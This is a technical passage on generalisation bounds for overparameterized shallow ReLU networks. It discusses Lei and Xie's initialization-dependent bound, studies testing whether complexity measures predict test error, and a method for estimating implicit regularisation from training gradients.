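An untrained network cannot have overfitted, so the growth in the last column reflects the random weights and not the data. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore measure how far the weights have moved. For a network with one output they define

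κ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖,

where w_j⁰ is the vector of input weights with which neuron j starts. If training moves the input weights in the example by a total distance of 1 (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) and leaves the output weights at their starting size, κ is at most 1 at every width.

The movement does not determine the whole function, because the starting neurons already compute something. The proof handles this by splitting the network into two sums:

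f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(w_j⁰·x) + Σ_j v_j (σ(w_j·x) − σ(w_j⁰·x)).

The first sum is a network with frozen random neurons. Its contribution to the bound depends on the sum of the squared output weights, as in a kernel method. In the second sum, moving a neuron changes its output at x by at most ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖‖x‖, so κ plays the role that total mass plays in the variation norm. Up to constants, logarithms and a term of order 1/√n, the resulting bound on the gap is

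(‖v‖/n) √(Σ_j Σ_i σ(w_j⁰·x_i)²) + (κ/n) √(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²).

The second term depends on the width only through its logarithm. Lei and Xie report that the first term does not grow with the width for the random initial weights they use.

Earlier bounds of this kind used the product of the total movement and ‖v‖. With one output, this product is never smaller than κ. The difference is largest when few neurons move. If 10,000 neurons have output weights of equal size and only one moves, κ is 100 times smaller than the product.

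Lei and Xie tested the bound on two binary tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST (13,007 images) and airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). Each input was a vector of 1,024 values with Euclidean length 1. Network widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 for MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The widest network had about 268 million input weights, or about 20,000 per training image. They trained ReLU networks by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 256 images. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. They repeated each run with five random seeds.

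They then computed the new bound, seven earlier ones and the standard path-norm bound, including all constants except a smoothness constant in one of the earlier bounds, which they omitted because the ReLU is not smooth. Only the new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both data sets. It also depended least on the width.

This result limits the size of κ. In the MNIST task, the new bound contains the term 0.074(κ + 1), so it can be below 1 only if κ < 12.5, even for the network with 262,144 neurons. The corresponding coefficient for the standard path norm is 0.035. The new bound therefore improves on the standard one entirely because the weights move little, despite its worse constants.

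A bound below 1 is still a weak guarantee. Random guessing misclassifies half the images, so a bound of 0.8 would not show that a network had learned anything. One must also add the training loss to get a bound on the test loss. The tasks are easy, and training briefly with a small learning rate helps keep the weights near their starting values. Lei and Xie did not train networks on random labels, which would have shown whether κ rises when a network memorises noise. Training could stop at an error of nearly 0.1, so the results also do not show that the bound stays below 1 for networks that fit their data exactly.

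These numbers also measure something different from the variation norm, because κ depends on where training started, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different values of κ. Small weight changes are typical of the lazy regime. The best numerical guarantee for wide shallow networks therefore comes from a quantity that combines an ℓ2 measure of the frozen part with an ℓ1 measure of the change.

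Lei and Xie also prove that this kind of analysis cannot give much better bounds. They consider all networks whose input weights lie within a given distance of their initial values and whose output weights have at most a given length. If that distance exceeds the length of the shortest initial weight vector, the Rademacher complexity of this set matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. A much tighter guarantee would have to use further information, such as which of these networks training reaches.

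### Norms and test error across many networks

A generalisation bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested such rankings in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 complexity measures with how well the networks generalised. Some measures looked promising, and others surprisingly failed.

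*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the study by Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million ranking comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one group of comparisons. The averages that Jiang and colleagues used had hidden such failures. Some measures were reliable in 90 percent of the groups on SVHN, but none was robust across both data sets. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. Its fragility scores, for three architectures on two image data sets, are 0 for the number of parameters, about 0.5 for a measure based on the flatness of the minimum, and higher for at least one other measure.

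These failures are consistent with the theorems, which bound the test error from above and do not imply that it rises with the norm. Two networks with bounds of 18 and 4.5 may both have an error of 1 percent, or the one with the larger bound may have the lower error. The studies also used deep networks, so they provide at best indirect evidence about the variation norm of shallow networks.

Even when a measure correlates with test error, this does not show that a small norm causes good prediction, because the settings that change the norm, such as width, also change other things. Lei and Xie found that the standard path norm is much larger than κ and more sensitive to width, while Neyshabur and colleagues found that wider networks have lower test error. So among networks that differ only in width, a larger path norm can accompany better predictions, even if a smaller norm helps when everything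 else is equal.

Changing the norm deliberately is a better test than observing it, but it is hard to change the norm alone. In the ten-dimensional simulation by Liang, Qiao and colleagues, the step size changed along with the penalty. A cleaner design would keep the architecture, starting weights and step size fixed, vary only the penalty strength λ, and measure both the training loss and a norm of the resulting function. The exact formula gives this norm for functions of one input, but with many inputs the experiment can only track the path norm or a similar upper bound.

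### Inferring the penalty from the gradients

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates which explicit penalty would make the trained weights optimal, rather than computing a norm. At a minimum of loss plus penalty, the two gradients cancel, so the method takes a family of penalties and chooses the one whose gradient best cancels that of the loss. Suppose a model has one weight θ and loss ½(3 − θ)², and training stops at θ = 2. The loss gradient is −1 and the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)θ² is 2λ, so λ = ½. Such a match is always possible with a single weight, but with thousands of weights, one value of λ has to fit all of them. The share of the squared gradient that it explains measures how well the penalty describes training.

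Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on deep ReLU networks trained with known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, using 36 combinations of penalty strengths and ten data sets for each. It accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength. Very small penalties barely affect the weights, and very large ones push so many weights towards zero that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties become hard to distinguish.

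Rudoler and colleagues also recovered the effect of stopping gradient descent early in linear regression. For a direction in which the data have variance s, theory predicts that stopping after t steps of size η is equivalent to a squared penalty of strength s/((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1). With s = 1 and η = 0.1, the strength is 0.54 after ten steps and about 0.00003 after 100. The estimates matched the predicted decay closely. Earlier theory had also shown that gradient descent with step size η approximately follows the gradient flow of a modified loss, which adds η/4 times the squared length of the loss gradient. They compared this predicted strength, η/4, with the strength they estimated from the training path.

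The method was less successful with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For linear models, dropout acts roughly like an ℓ2 penalty that adapts to the data. In networks trained on MNIST, a plain ℓ2 penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient, even at its best-fitting strength. When Rudoler and colleagues retrained the networks with the fitted penalty instead of dropout, they did not recover the original test performance.

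Rudoler and colleagues fitted penalties on weights rather than norms of functions, but the two are closely related. For a shallow ReLU network, an ℓ2 penalty on all weights is weight decay, so a near-perfect fit would mean training had reached a stationary point of the weight decay problem. Such a point need not have the smallest variation norm, as in the example with two perpendicular inputs.

The method also gives no information in the case most important to the theory of implicit bias. If a network trained on the square loss fits its data exactly, the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero whichever interpolant training reached. The penalty would have to be estimated from the training path instead. The logistic loss is more promising because its gradient is never exactly zero. According to the theory for homogeneous networks, this gradient should eventually align with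 the weights, as it would under a small ℓ2 penalty. Measuring that alignment in shallow ReLU networks would test the gradient flow theorems without the need to compute a variation norm.
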